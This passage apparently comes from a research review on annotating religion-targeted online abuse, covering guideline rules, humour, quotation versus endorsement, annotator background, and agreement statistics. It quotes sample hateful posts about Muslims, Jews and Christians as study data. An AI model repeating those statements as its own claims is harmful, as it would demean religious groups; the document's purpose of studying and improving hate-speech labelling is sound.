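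Claims of religious superiority are part of what many religions teach. Many Christians believe that Christ's revelation needs no successor, and Islamic teaching holds that the Quran completes and corrects the earlier scriptures. Annotators who applied the superiority rule evenly would have to label a lot of ordinary preaching as hate. If they applied it only to ruder preaching, they would be following a rule about tone that isn't in the guidelines.

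A narrower rule would probably work better. A claim would count if it ranks the believers, for instance by calling Muslims less civilised or less deserving of rights, but not if it only ranks two scriptures by how true they are. The guidelines' example, "Christian supremacy", fits this rule, but the Quran tweet doesn't.

The rule on ill-founded criticism creates a different problem because it requires annotators to check facts. One tweet in the corpus claims that Jews believe non-Jews are a sort of animal created to serve them. An annotator can disprove this by looking up Jewish teaching. Another tweet accuses "christians and christianity" of enabling sexual abuse. Inquiries have documented abuse in several churches, so the accusation is well founded for some institutions but ill founded for Christians in general. Two careful annotators could check different halves of the accusation and reach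 opposite conclusions unless the guidelines specify which half to check.

The same rule also covers disputes within a religion, and the anti-Christianity label explicitly includes criticism of Christian subgroups by other Christians. Some sectarian posts clearly belong in a hate-speech corpus. In one of the English examples, the writer tells Ahmadi Muslims, members of a movement that many other Muslims reject, that they are apostates who deserve death. But an annotator could also label a Protestant's attack on the Catholic teaching about saints as hate against Christianity if they find the attack unconvincing.

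Annotators can handle questions of fact if they have a procedure. In *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026), six annotators sorted 4,784 hateful posts into misinformation, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, dehumanization and "non-factual" hate, such as expressions of disgust. They first labelled 500 posts independently and discussed their disagreements. The team then wrote decision rules and evidence requirements for the difficult boundaries, including the one between a stereotype and a false claim. Average pairwise kappa on the remaining posts was about 0.915.

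This is encouraging, but every post in the collection already counted as hate, so nobody had to decide whether a criticism was false enough to be abusive. Falsehood also seems to be a poor test for hate. Of 583 posts about Muslims, 101 are misinformation and 99 are non-factual hate, which makes no checkable claim. A reasonable compromise is to ask annotators to write down the claim and the evidence against it, and to count a false claim only if it is about believers in general.

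Ramponi and colleagues released labels that don't show which of the nine kinds of animosity a tweet belongs to, so a user who rejects the superiority rule can only drop the whole animosity label. This would remove 351 of the 663 English tweets, including any Holocaust denial.

### Criticism and ridicule

A criticism can be both well founded and contemptuous, and annotators find it hard to agree on tone. The most direct recent evidence comes from politics, not religion. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) each labelled the same 1,000 German tweets for *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*. The labels were "antagonization", for presenting the target as an enemy or attacking it with insults, ridicule or belittlement; "criticism", for objecting to actions or ideas without doing any of this; and "none", for all other tweets. They disagreed on 256 tweets, with a kappa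 of 0.57.

Many of the disputes fell into two groups. When one annotator chose "none" and the other chose "criticism", the criticism was often implicit or depended on context. When one chose "criticism" and the other chose "antagonization", they mostly disagreed about where criticism ends and ridicule begins. Examples include sarcastic descriptions and the word "panicmongering" in tweets about Covid-19. Both annotators knew that ridicule counted as antagonization, since they had developed the codebook, but they disagreed about whether particular phrases were ridicule.

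Religious equivalents are easy to find. An atheist who calls the Bible a book of fairy tales both denies that it is true and ridicules it. The political rule would need some changes to suit such posts, because ridicule of a politician is usually aimed at a person, while ridicule in religious debate is often aimed at a doctrine. The British definition of anti-Muslim hostility explicitly protects ridicule of Islam. A team with a definition like that could instruct annotators to ignore ridicule of a doctrine and count ridicule of the people who hold it. Annotators would then label "The Bible is a fairy tale" as criticism and "Christians have the minds of children" as abuse.

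Some annotators will still think that "fairy tale" implies that Christians are childish, and a more precise definition of ridicule won't persuade them. It is probably more useful to list the phrases that recur in the data, decide on each once, and add the decisions to the guidelines. This makes the labels consistent, though a different team could reasonably have decided the other way.

### What a joke is aimed at

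Ramponi and colleagues treat abusive jokes as a separate form of hate because they are often sarcastic or metaphorical. Their English example is a pun about the sexual abuse of boys in Catholic churches. Its target could be abusive priests, the Church that employed them or even the victims, but it has little to do with ordinary Catholics. Under the level 2 rules, a joke about the Church as an institution would not count as religious hate. Their Italian example is a joke that mocks Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Both jokes are labeled "abusive humor", so a user can't separate them by form of hate.

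Guidelines for satire should start with the butt of the joke, which may be a doctrine, the clergy or the believers, because a joke can name a group without making fun of it. The corpus for HaHackathon, a 2021 competition on detecting humour and offence, was built with this in mind. According to *Don't Take it Personally* (2022), 2,000 of the 10,000 texts came from a collection of short jokes. In half of these, the butt was a common target of hate speech, such as women or a religious minority. The other half mentioned such a group but made fun of something else. A detector or a careless annotator reacting only to the word "Muslim" would do badly on these jokes.

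Even when the target is clear, the author's intention may not be. Someone parodying a bigot can write exactly what a bigot would, and an annotator who sees only one post usually can't tell the two apart. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations, most of which monitor and report online hate, before building *HateCheck*, a suite of short test posts for hate-speech detectors. They left humour out because they found no broad consensus on when a joke is hateful, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing".

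The HaHackathon annotators judged whether a text was meant to be funny and separately rated how offensive it was from 1 to 5. Neither judgement requires guessing whether the author hates anyone, which makes the task easier. A team labelling religion-targeted abuse could similarly label the message an ordinary reader would take from a post, and separately flag possible satire. This would label some genuine satire as abusive, but excusing anything that might be satire would give bigots an easy defence.

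Annotators also need to know whether humour makes abuse milder. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which dark humour relaxed norms against prejudice and made people more tolerant of discrimination. If those findings hold, a joke may disguise hostility without reducing its effect, though this doesn't apply to every joke that mentions a religion.

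It is better to record humour and severity separately. In the scheme of Ramponi and colleagues, humour is one of several forms, and the English crowd workers had to pick one main form for each tweet. Of the 50 English tweets labelled as humour, 16 had a tie between humour and another form, compared with 49 of the 400 labelled as animosity. The numbers are small, but they are what one would expect if many abusive jokes are also insults or stereotypes. A separate tick box for humour would have let the workers record it alongside another form.

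### How far annotators agree on offensive humour

Several teams have measured agreement on humour of this kind, but they asked annotators very different questions. Sharshar and colleagues had seven annotators label every joke in an English and Arabic collection as harmful or safe. Kasu, Rehman and colleagues (2025), in *D-HUMOR*, trained three students to find dark humour in 4,379 memes from Reddit. Johns, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *When Jokes Cross the Line*, did the same kind of work on short YouTube videos, with three of its authors as annotators. Six doctoral students classified short texts for *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition* (2024), using psychological styles of humour that include self-deprecating and aggressive jokes.

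| Study | Items used to measure agreement | Judgement | Agreement (kappa or alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharshar and colleagues | 3,000 texts | Harmful or safe | 0.87 |
| Sharshar and colleagues | 6,005 images | Harmful or safe | 0.84 |
| Sharshar and colleagues | 1,202 videos | Harmful or safe | 0.81 |
| Kasu and colleagues | 4,379 memes | Dark humour or not | 0.70 |
| Kasu and colleagues | 4,379 memes | Mild, moderate or severe | 0.59 |
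| Johns and colleagues | 200 videos | Humorous or not | 0.61 |
| Johns and colleagues | 200 videos | Regular or dark humour | 0.72 |
| Johns and colleagues | 200 videos | Target category | 0.83 |
| *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition* | 100 texts | Style of humour | 0.28 |

None of these studies gives a separate figure for religious targets. The Kasu and Johns studies have no category for religion, so jokes about it presumably went under "other". Ramponi and colleagues report agreement on whether a tweet is religious hate, but not on whether it is abusive humor.

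The high scores of Sharshar and colleagues are probably due in large part to their rule, which appears in two versions. In one version, a joke is harmful if it uses a sensitive theme such as religion "to demean or target any person". In the other, it is harmful if it includes religious, sexual, violent or similar themes "capable of causing discomfort", and safe only if it has none of them. Their examples suggest that annotators followed the broader version. A pun about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to "study hard" is labelled harmful, although it demeans nobody.

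Spotting a theme is much easier than judging what a joke implies about people, so high agreement is unsurprising. But the broader version of the rule would count a gentle joke about a rabbi's long sermons as being as harmful as a joke about the Holocaust. A corpus labeled that way would be nearly useless for separating satire from religion-targeted abuse, even if its kappa were high.

The figures from Johns and colleagues are more relevant to the rule about the butt of the joke. Their annotators agreed more on the target than on whether a video was humorous, which is a reason to ask annotators about the target rather than make them decide whether something is "really" a joke. The evidence is weak, though, because 86% of the videos in the full collection have no sensitive target and the agreement sample had only 200 videos.

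### Using abuse and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the words to make a claim. Someone who writes "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions the claim to reject it. Both examples come from Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. Counter-speech, meaning posts that answer, report or condemn abuse, often has to mention it. Across 1,826 pairs of harmful posts and replies, covering hate and misinformation, the longest run of text shared by a post and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

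Quotation marks don't reliably show whether a post is abusive or is mentioning someone else's abuse. In another of their pairs, the abusive post says that children are "being forced fed with this 'Islam' nonsense in schools", and the reply is "What do you mean by being forced fed?" The abusive post puts scare quotes around "Islam", while the reply repeats the other writer's phrase without quotation marks. An annotator who treated quotation marks as evidence of mention would get both posts wrong. The reply also contains no explicit condemnation, and only its questioning tone shows that the writer disagrees.

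HateCheck has two tests for posts that denounce hate, and Muslims are the only religious group it covers. One set of 173 posts quotes the hate, as in "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful." The other set, of 141 posts, refers to the hate without quoting it in full, as in "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting." The correct label for all of them is non-hateful. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google, got only 15.6% of the quoting posts right, and two detectors built on the language model BERT got 26.6% and 32.9%. A fourth system, SiftNinja, got 79.8% right, but it also missed more than 90% of the most explicit statements of hatred, so it scored well mainly because it rarely flagged anything, not because it could tell quoted hate from endorsed hate.

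Later systems do much better. Gligorić and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of counter-speech as hate, though on a different and fairly small set of posts. When they asked it directly whether the harmful language was used or mentioned, it mistook mention for use in 20% of the counter-speech. Across hate and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose use or mention it had misjudged, but only 4.5% of the others. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

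Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran four current language models on HateCheck. All scored at least 0.953 on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to hateful and non-hateful posts, but one, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote abuse (15.6%). Its stated reason for flagging one of them was that the text "repeats a derogatory phrase", even though the text presented the phrase as a quotation. Its errors were spread evenly across the target groups, so they don't seem specific to Muslims.

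Some people think that repeating a slur causes harm whatever the purpose, and an annotator could hold the same view. When guidelines don't mention quotation, each annotator has to decide how to treat it. The label definitions published by Ramponi and colleagues have no rule on quotation.

Models can also make the opposite error and let abuse through. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) describes a test on misogyny in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English). Half of the 144 posts used slurs and half condemned them, and the researchers masked the slurs so that a model could only go by the surrounding words. The best of the older-style models flagged none of the 72 posts that condemned slurs, but it also missed 14 of the 72 that used them. The clues available were phrases such as "mat bolo" (don't say) and "galat" (wrong). A rule that excuses any post containing a disapproving word would probably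 fail in the same way, because people can also express disapproval while abusing someone.

HateCheck is also easier to label than real data. Röttger and colleagues wrote the test posts to have clear labels and had five annotators check each one. They discarded any post on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other post from the same template. The kappa of 0.93 before this clean-up therefore measures agreement on clear cases. The posts that quote abuse all openly condemn it. On social media, users also repeat abuse without comment, share headlines that contain it, or present their own abuse as other people's ("I'm not saying this, but a lot of people are").

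Pournaki and Olbrich instructed their language model to use the label "none" if the author merely reports or quotes an attack, so "Some critics claim that the government is corrupt" doesn't count as criticism. This works well for news reports. Applied to religion, the rule would also exempt "Some people say that every Muslim is a terrorist", which might be a report or an insinuation. A rule for religious abuse should cover cases where the writer's attitude to the quoted words is unclear.

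Annotation rules should also cover counter-speech that is itself abusive, such as a post that condemns an antisemitic remark and then calls all Muslims antisemites. Gligorić and colleagues quote a TikTok policy that exempts only "non-harassing" counter-speech. Annotators could apply the same limit by judging only what the writer adds to the quoted words.

### Three posts and one list of questions

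Suppose a team uses the definition from Ramponi and colleagues and has put the rules above into an ordered list:

1. Does the post contain someone else's words? If the writer rejects them, set them aside. If the writer endorses them, treat them as the writer's own.
2. If the post is a joke, what does it claim or take for granted once the humour is removed?
3. Is any hostility in the post aimed at a doctrine, at clergy or an institution, or at believers?
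4. Does it apply to the whole religion or to believers in general, or only to people who do a particular thing?
5. If it is general, what form does it take, and is the post also a joke?

The annotators receive three invented posts:

- **Criticism:** "The rule on secret confession protects abusers, and Catholics who defend it are protecting them too."
- **Joke:** "My rabbi says God has a plan for everyone. Mine is apparently to pay for the synagogue roof."
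- **Quotation:** "'These Muslims are animals.' Heard on the bus this morning. Interesting times."

| Question | Criticism | Joke | Quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quoted words | None | Harmless | **Split:** does the writer reject them? |
| 2. Meaning of the joke | Not a joke | **Split:** "synagogues need money" or "Jews are after money"? | Not a joke |
| 3. Target | A church rule and its defenders | Clergy, or Jews | None, or Muslims |
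| 4. Breadth | **Split:** some Catholics or most? | One rabbi, or Jews in general | None, or Muslims in general |
| 5. Possible labels | Not abusive, or animosity | Not abusive, or animosity with a tick for humour | Not abusive, or dehumanization |

Annotators can agree on the criticism until they reach question 4. Some will take "Catholics who defend it" to mean the people who argue for the rule in public. Others will reason that the Church requires the secrecy of confession and that most practising Catholics accept it, so the accusation covers nearly all of them. The team could settle this by telling annotators to read a limiting phrase literally unless the rest of the post contradicts it. Under that rule, the post would not be abusive.

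The joke divides annotators earlier, at question 2. It still works if they replace the rabbi with a vicar and the synagogue with a church, which suggests that it is about fundraising. But the replacement also removes the old stereotype about Jews and money, and an annotator who has often seen that stereotype may think it is the reason someone would share the joke. "My rabbi" suggests that the writer is Jewish, but anybody can type those words. If a stereotype counts only when the joke depends on it, annotators would have to label this post non-abusive, though some would still think the rule was wrong.

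Annotators disagree on the first question because "Interesting times" could express dismay at the remark or quiet approval of it, and nothing else in the post shows which. The team needs a rule for such cases. If unclear quotations count as abusive, detectors trained on the corpus will learn to flag people who report what they have heard or suffered, including Muslims. Counting them as non-abusive will let some users spread abuse undetected by putting it in quotation marks. The second mistake seems less harmful for a single ambiguous post, but the team can avoid imposing either default on everyone by adding a label for quotations where the writer's attitude is unclear.

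## Choosing annotators

Even detailed guidelines leave some posts to the annotator's judgement, which may depend on the annotator's own religion and experience. A woman who has had strangers shout "go home" at her because of her headscarf might see a threat in a tweet that another careful annotator reads as a complaint about immigration. Corpus builders therefore have to decide whether to recruit members of the groups the posts attack, and how many. An annotator's background seems to change some labels. The differences are large in one small, much-cited corpus but mostly mild in bigger samples, which include few Muslim or Jewish annotators.

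### Six annotators and 1,120 tweets

In *Whose Opinions Matter?*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021) built the HS-Brexit corpus to compare two groups of annotators. It holds 1,120 English tweets from late June 2016, around the Brexit referendum, picked at random from tweets containing words such as "immigrant", "Muslim" and "rapefugee". One group had three volunteers of Muslim background, who were immigrants, children of immigrants or students from developing countries. The control group had three researchers of Western background with experience in linguistic annotation. All six had the same training and guidelines, and gave every tweet four yes-or-no labels.

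| Label | Kappa, all six | Kappa, Muslim group | Kappa, control group | Kappa, pairs across the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| Offensiveness | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.38 |
| Stereotype | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.43 |

On hate speech, any two people from the same group agreed more than any two people from different groups. This pattern did not hold for stereotypes, where one of the three researchers in the control group agreed more with the three Muslim annotators (0.41 to 0.43) than with either of the other two researchers (0.37 and 0.23).

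The groups split completely over hate speech on 62 tweets (5.5%), and each time all three Muslim annotators voted for hate and all three controls against. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) noted the same pattern in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, when they reused the corpus for a competition. One of these tweets mentions "a raping murdering savage refugee terrorist". The Muslim group also voted yes in 49 of the 50 complete splits over offensiveness, but in only 7 of the 12 over stereotypes, so they weren't simply ticking every box more often. None of them saw hate speech in a tweet that proposed deporting the British politician Anna Soubry, but two of the three controls did.

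Some of the disagreements may come from the dispute over whether condemning a religion also attacks its followers. One tweet names "the two biggest evils in the world" as "Islam and lily white progressive idiots". All three Muslim annotators called it aggressive, and none of the controls did. The tweet condemns Islam but doesn't mention Muslims, so a reader who separates the two could find it rude but not an attack on Muslims.

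These 62 tweets are a large number for this corpus, in which Akhtar and colleagues count only 106 hateful tweets and all six annotators agreed that a tweet was hateful just 13 times. Leonardelli and colleagues gave tied tweets a random gold label, so the label was random whenever the two groups took opposite sides.

To check that the difference really followed the annotators' backgrounds, Akhtar and colleagues calculated a polarization index for each tweet:

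$$P = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} \times (1 - a)$$

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure agreement within each group, and *a* measures agreement among all six people. Each ranges from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. If both groups are unanimous but disagree with each other, P is 1. If one group is unanimous for hate and the other divides two to one against it, P is 0.49. For hate speech, the index averaged 0.14 with the real groups and no more than 0.09 with any other division of the six annotators. This is reasonable evidence that the grouping is meaningful, but six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the real groups would have the highest average by chance about one time in ten.

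The study can't show that religion caused the difference, because the two groups also differed in migration history, where their families came from and whether they had annotated text before. Any of these could make someone more or less willing to call a tweet hateful, and three people in each group are too few to separate the effects.

Three people also can't represent a population, however many tweets they label. If 60% of British Muslims would call a tweet hateful, there is still a 35% chance that at least two of three picked at random would not. The volunteers were not picked at random, and their fairly high agreement may partly reflect their similar lives as students and migrants.

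The corpus is also known for an experiment in which Akhtar and colleagues trained the 2018 model BERT to detect hate speech, using each group's labels separately. The detector trained on the Muslim group's labels reached an F1 of 0.74 for hate speech, compared with 0.51 for the control group's labels and 0.68 for everyone's. The two group detectors disagreed on 40 of the 168 test tweets. At the corpus's overall rate, only about 16 of the 168 would be hateful, so a few tweets could account for much of the gap in F1. The experiment now matters mainly as an early argument for keeping each group's labels separate.

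### What larger samples show

The pattern is milder in a much larger dataset. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) analysed 135,556 labels from 8,472 American crowd workers on posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The workers reported their own religion, race, age and other characteristics, and the data also record whom each post targets, so the researchers could compare, for instance, how Christians and non-Christians labelled the same posts about Christians.

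Two people's labels for the same post often match, so the researchers looked at the cases where they differ. They calculated how far those differences lean in one direction:

$$I = \frac{\text{times the group chose the more hateful label} - \text{times it chose the less hateful label}}{\text{all differing labels}}$$

An intensity (I) of 0 means the differences cancel out. A value of 0.25 means members of the group chose the more hateful label in five of every eight differences.

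The researchers could compare how members and outsiders flagged hate against 29 groups, and they found a significant difference for 16. Members flagged more than outsiders did in ten of these groups and less in six. Differences in intensity were mostly within 0.25 in either direction, though a few groups, including transgender people, the elderly and Mormons, showed large differences. Members of a targeted group are therefore somewhat more likely than outsiders to see hate in a post, but a corpus builder can't assume this of any particular group.

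The annotators' religion also made a difference when the post was about someone else. Religious people generally flagged more than other annotators, and atheists flagged less. Giorgi and colleagues' clearest examples for atheists are posts about people with impaired hearing or sight. This looks like a general difference in how readily people call something hateful rather than a special tolerance for abuse of believers. The paper calls such differences over- and underestimation, but only relative to other annotators, since the data contain no correct answer.

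The dataset is less useful for studying individual religions than its size suggests. The paper presents its results for Muslims, Jews and Christians only in a colour-coded chart, and Mormons are the only religious group it singles out in the written results. The sample also has a serious imbalance between the targets of abuse and the annotators.

| Group | Annotators | Times recorded as a target |
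|---|---|---|
| Christians | 3,350 | 6,982 |
| Atheists | 1,608 | 953 |
| Jews | 128 | 6,924 |
| Mormons | 60 | 953 |
| Muslims | 56 | 12,509 |
| Hindus | 37 | 1,285 |

Each annotator labelled about 16 posts. If the posts were distributed evenly, the 56 Muslim annotators would have supplied fewer than 100 labels on posts about Muslims, and the 128 Jewish annotators a little over 100 on posts about Jews. Christians would have supplied well over 2,000 on posts about Christians. The dataset provides a good deal of evidence about how Christians label abuse of Christians, but it can't settle whether the pattern in HS-Brexit holds for Muslims in general.

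Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, had earlier studied the same collection with a statistical model from educational testing. The model separates how hateful a comment is from how strict the annotator is:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log odds that an annotator picks rating *k* over the next rating down. It rises with the hatefulness of the comment (θ) but falls with the difficulty of the question (δ), the annotator's reluctance to give high ratings (α) and the rarity of the rating itself (τ). A question about genocide is more difficult than one about disrespect because fewer comments count as genocidal. An annotator whose α is lower for comments about one group than for comments about another is more sensitive to abuse of the first group.

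They applied the model mainly to race. For a typical Black annotator, the odds of choosing a higher rating were 1.42 times as great when a comment targeted Black people as when it targeted white people, compared with 0.97 times for a typical white annotator. Most individual annotators showed no significant lean, so a clear difference between groups is a poor guide to how one person will label.

Religion mattered in this analysis too, although the comments were about race. Compared with Christians, non-religious annotators were relatively more sensitive to comments about Black people than to comments about white people. This is compatible with atheists flagging less overall, because it compares responses to two kinds of comment, not total flags. Political ideology showed a stronger association, and because ideology and religion are often correlated in the United States, some of the apparent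 effect of religion may be political. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which tested several toxicity datasets for divisions between groups of annotators, links polarized labels most consistently to ethnicity and gender. It also finds larger differences between annotators whose views on religion are further apart.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly for religious groups by recruiting members of each targeted group. It includes 882 posts about Muslims and 828 about Jews, all based on machine-written statements. Three members of the group and three outsiders, all living in the United States, rated how toxic each post would be to the group. Across the study's eight groups, members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and usually it was the outsiders who called the post toxic.

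For posts about Jews, outsiders were likewise more inclined to see harm than Jews were. For posts about Muslims, disagreements ran about equally in both directions, unlike in HS-Brexit, where they ran 62 to 0. The difference may arise because the Muslim annotators in HS-Brexit were mostly migrants or their children, because the tweets came from a heated campaign about immigration, or because those annotators applied a definition of hate speech. Suvarna and colleagues instead asked people to judge the effect on the targeted group, so outsiders had to guess how Jews or Muslims would react, and they seem to have overestimated how harmful Jews would find the posts.

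Suvarna and colleagues found that the choice of annotators made a modest difference to their detectors. A model trained on group members' labels matched members' judgements on 75.2% of test posts, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels. A model trained on a majority vote of both groups reached 74.9%, about two posts fewer out of 669 than the model trained on members' labels.

All of these comparisons treat a religious group as a unit. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) objects that comparing members with outsiders hides disagreement within a community, particularly over slurs that some members use among themselves and others find offensive. The point also applies to religion, since a secular Jew and an Orthodox Jew, or a Muslim and someone who has left Islam but whom strangers still treat as a Muslim, may react quite differently to the same post.

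### Stereotypes and personal memories

An annotator's opinion of a group may matter as much as whether they belong to it. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023) studied this with American adults. According to the preprint, *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, 857 participants first rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims and Jews, for friendliness, helpfulness, violence and intelligence. They then labelled seven posts about each group, which the researchers had chosen because trained annotators disagreed about them.

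Participants who rated a group as more intelligent labelled more of the posts about it as hate speech. Each extra point on the eight-point scale was associated with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more across the full scale. Participants also disagreed more with one another about groups they considered less intelligent. Ratings of warmth, which combined the other three traits, had no significant effect on either outcome.

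The researchers interpret this as people ignoring abuse of groups they hold in low regard. That is plausible, but the study measured an association, and intelligence was its only measure of competence. It also pooled the eight groups, so we don't know whether the effect is as strong for Muslims or Jews as it is for communists or liberals. This matters for corpus builders because annotators on a team with no Muslim members could share a low opinion of Muslims and fail to flag the same abusive posts without anyone noticing.

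The same preprint looked for a similar effect among 18 trained research assistants, who labelled 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network. They had not described their own stereotypes, so the researchers estimated common stereotypes from how often a group's name occurs near words for competence and warmth in English text. Trained annotators also disagreed more over posts about groups with a less favourable stereotype. But they labelled fewer posts about supposedly competent groups as hateful, the reverse of the result for untrained participants. Training may have taught them to look for hate against its usual targets, or those targets may attract more abuse on Gab.

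Annotators' own memories may also affect their labels if something brings them to mind. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested this with a procedure called AXLE. Annotators read a short story about a public dispute, then answered a chatbot's questions about their own lives for up to five turns. For the religion items, the story was about a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority's religious holiday. The software turned each person's answers into a short first-person account, which stayed available while they labelled. A control group labelled the same items without these steps.

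The researchers wrote the items to sound like reasonable opinions to some readers and like coded hostility to others. One begins "I support religious freedom, but some belief systems just aren't compatible with liberal democracy." Annotators rated each item from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful). On the six items that were only about religion, the mean rating was below the midpoint of 3 in the control group (2.53) and above it among people who had recalled their experiences (3.33).

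This is a large shift, but it comes from only 24 people, 12 in each condition. Six were Muslim, six Christian, six non-religious, three Hindu and three Buddhist, and none was Jewish. Munir and colleagues treat the figures for single topics as descriptive. People who have just talked about their experience of prejudice might also guess that the researchers expect them to find prejudice, and label accordingly. The main evidence against this is that recalling experiences made the labels more varied over all 30 items taken together, whereas people trying to please the researchers would presumably have shifted their labels in the same direction. On the religion items, however, the labels did shift in the same direction and became no more varied, so this argument is weakest for those items.

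Among all 104 participants, people recruited for relevant experience, such as belonging to a minority religion, gave about the same harm ratings as the others but differed in how relevant they felt the items were to their own lives. If this holds up in larger studies, recruiting Muslims to label posts about Muslims may change the labels little unless the task also prompts them to use what they know. Such prompts would suit a descriptive corpus better than a prescriptive one, because someone who judges a post by a painful memory is giving a personal reading.

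### Annotators in different countries

Most annotators in the larger studies live in the United States, and a religious minority there may be the majority elsewhere. The best general warning comes from a 2018 study by Joni Salminen and colleagues, *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*, which Suvarna and colleagues cite. A team that hires one annotator from each of five countries could therefore mistake five personal views for national ones.

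Annotators who share a language can still disagree. ArMIS, another corpus in the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organized, contains 943 Arabic tweets labelled for sexism by a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. All three agreed on 65% of the tweets. In one disputed tweet, a user stops following another over a video that shows unveiled women, calling it a form of "spreading of reprehensible acts". One annotator considered the tweet sexist and two didn't.

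The label is about sexism, but the same problem would come up in a corpus of religion-targeted abuse. A conservative might read the tweet as ordinary piety, while a liberal might read it as contempt for women who don't follow a religious rule. Knowing that all three annotators speak Arabic would not let a researcher predict this split. The corpus has only one annotator for each political position, so it can't show whether politics, gender or personal taste produced the disagreement.

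India needs its own comparison because Hindus are the majority there and Muslims the largest minority, while both are small minorities in the United States. The 37 Hindus in Giorgi and colleagues' data labelled as members of an American minority, and they are too few to support firm conclusions even about American Hindus. Their answers are a poor guide to how Hindus in India would label a post about a mosque dispute. An Indian team would have to recruit both Hindus and Muslims, and probably people from several regions, because a local insult or the name of a local politician can be meaningless to people a few hundred miles away.

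### Experts, crowd workers and members of the targeted group

Corpus builders can hire trained specialists or a larger number of crowd workers, and the choice affects the labels. In a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem, which both Sachdeva and colleagues and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* discuss, crowd workers labelled more tweets as hate speech than feminist and anti-racism activists did. The activists were concerned about hate speech, so they were probably applying a narrower definition. This makes the confounding in HS-Brexit more serious, because the controls were also the experienced annotators, and experience alone might have made them less likely to call a tweet hateful.

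Specialists are easier to train and to consult about difficult posts, but they are few and often similar to one another. Two people with advanced degrees labelled the Brazilian Instagram comments in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026). The researchers surveyed both about their psychological, cultural and social background and included the answers with the corpus, which most teams don't do. However, two people are too few to show whether a particular trait affected the labels.

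A small trained team is enough for a prescriptive corpus, provided that members of the targeted religions take part in the pilot rounds, even if they don't label the whole corpus. They can point out a reading that others have missed, such as a coded insult, and the team can then decide whether the rule should cover it.

A descriptive corpus of what a community finds hateful needs far more people. Estimating the share of Muslims who would call a post hateful to within ten percentage points takes a random sample of about 100 Muslims, and hardly any team can afford that for every post. A team can realistically rotate a large pool of members, as Suvarna and colleagues did with 828 annotators in all, and draw conclusions about the group from many posts together, since the three members' votes on a single post are still weak evidence of how the group would judge it.

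A team that wants to find out what outsiders miss has to show members of the targeted group a random sample of the posts that outsiders unanimously judged not hateful. HS-Brexit is a strong argument against showing them only the posts on which other annotators disagree. The three controls agreed that none of the 62 completely split tweets was hateful, so that procedure would have sent none of these tweets to the Muslim annotators.

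### Asking annotators about their religion

These comparisons require the team to know its annotators' religion, and many teams never ask. Ramponi and colleagues state that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars them from collecting this information, which is too strong as a general account of the law. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing personal data that reveal religious beliefs, but it allows exceptions, including when the person has given explicit consent for a specified purpose, unless EU or national law rules this out. It also allows some scientific research that has a basis in law and suitable safeguards.

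A European team can usually ask annotators about their religion, as long as they are free to refuse. Akhtar and colleagues, at the University of Turin, recorded which of their volunteers had a Muslim background. In the American corpus that Sachdeva and colleagues studied, disclosing religious affiliation was voluntary, and nearly all annotators did so.

There are still good reasons for caution about publishing annotators' religion. Consent has to be free, which is doubtful when a professor asks a student who depends on the job. Annotators can also withdraw consent later, but a team can't recall copies of a corpus that others have downloaded. The risk of identification is greatest in small teams. If a paper thanks three annotators by name and the corpus lists one as Muslim, replacing their names with numbers won't protect them. A small team could publish only combined figures, or keep the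 information private and use it to check its own labels.

It may also be better to ask annotators about their experience as well as their affiliation. In the religion part of the AXLE study, Munir and colleagues recruited 12 Christians and non-religious people as annotators without relevant experience, but five of them reported direct personal experience of the topic. Recording someone only as "Christian" would not show that they had converted from Islam or were married to a Jew. The 12 also had to have been born in the country where they lived, so even a study designed to isolate religious experience may have mixed it with migration.

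### Limiting harm to annotators

Reading abuse for hours is unpleasant for anyone, and probably worse for the people it describes. Exposure differs enormously between projects. The 18 assistants who labelled the Gab posts each read 5,109 of them on average, according to *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*. At 30 seconds a post, that would take more than 40 hours. Suvarna and colleagues' annotators each gave about 48 labels in under half an hour.

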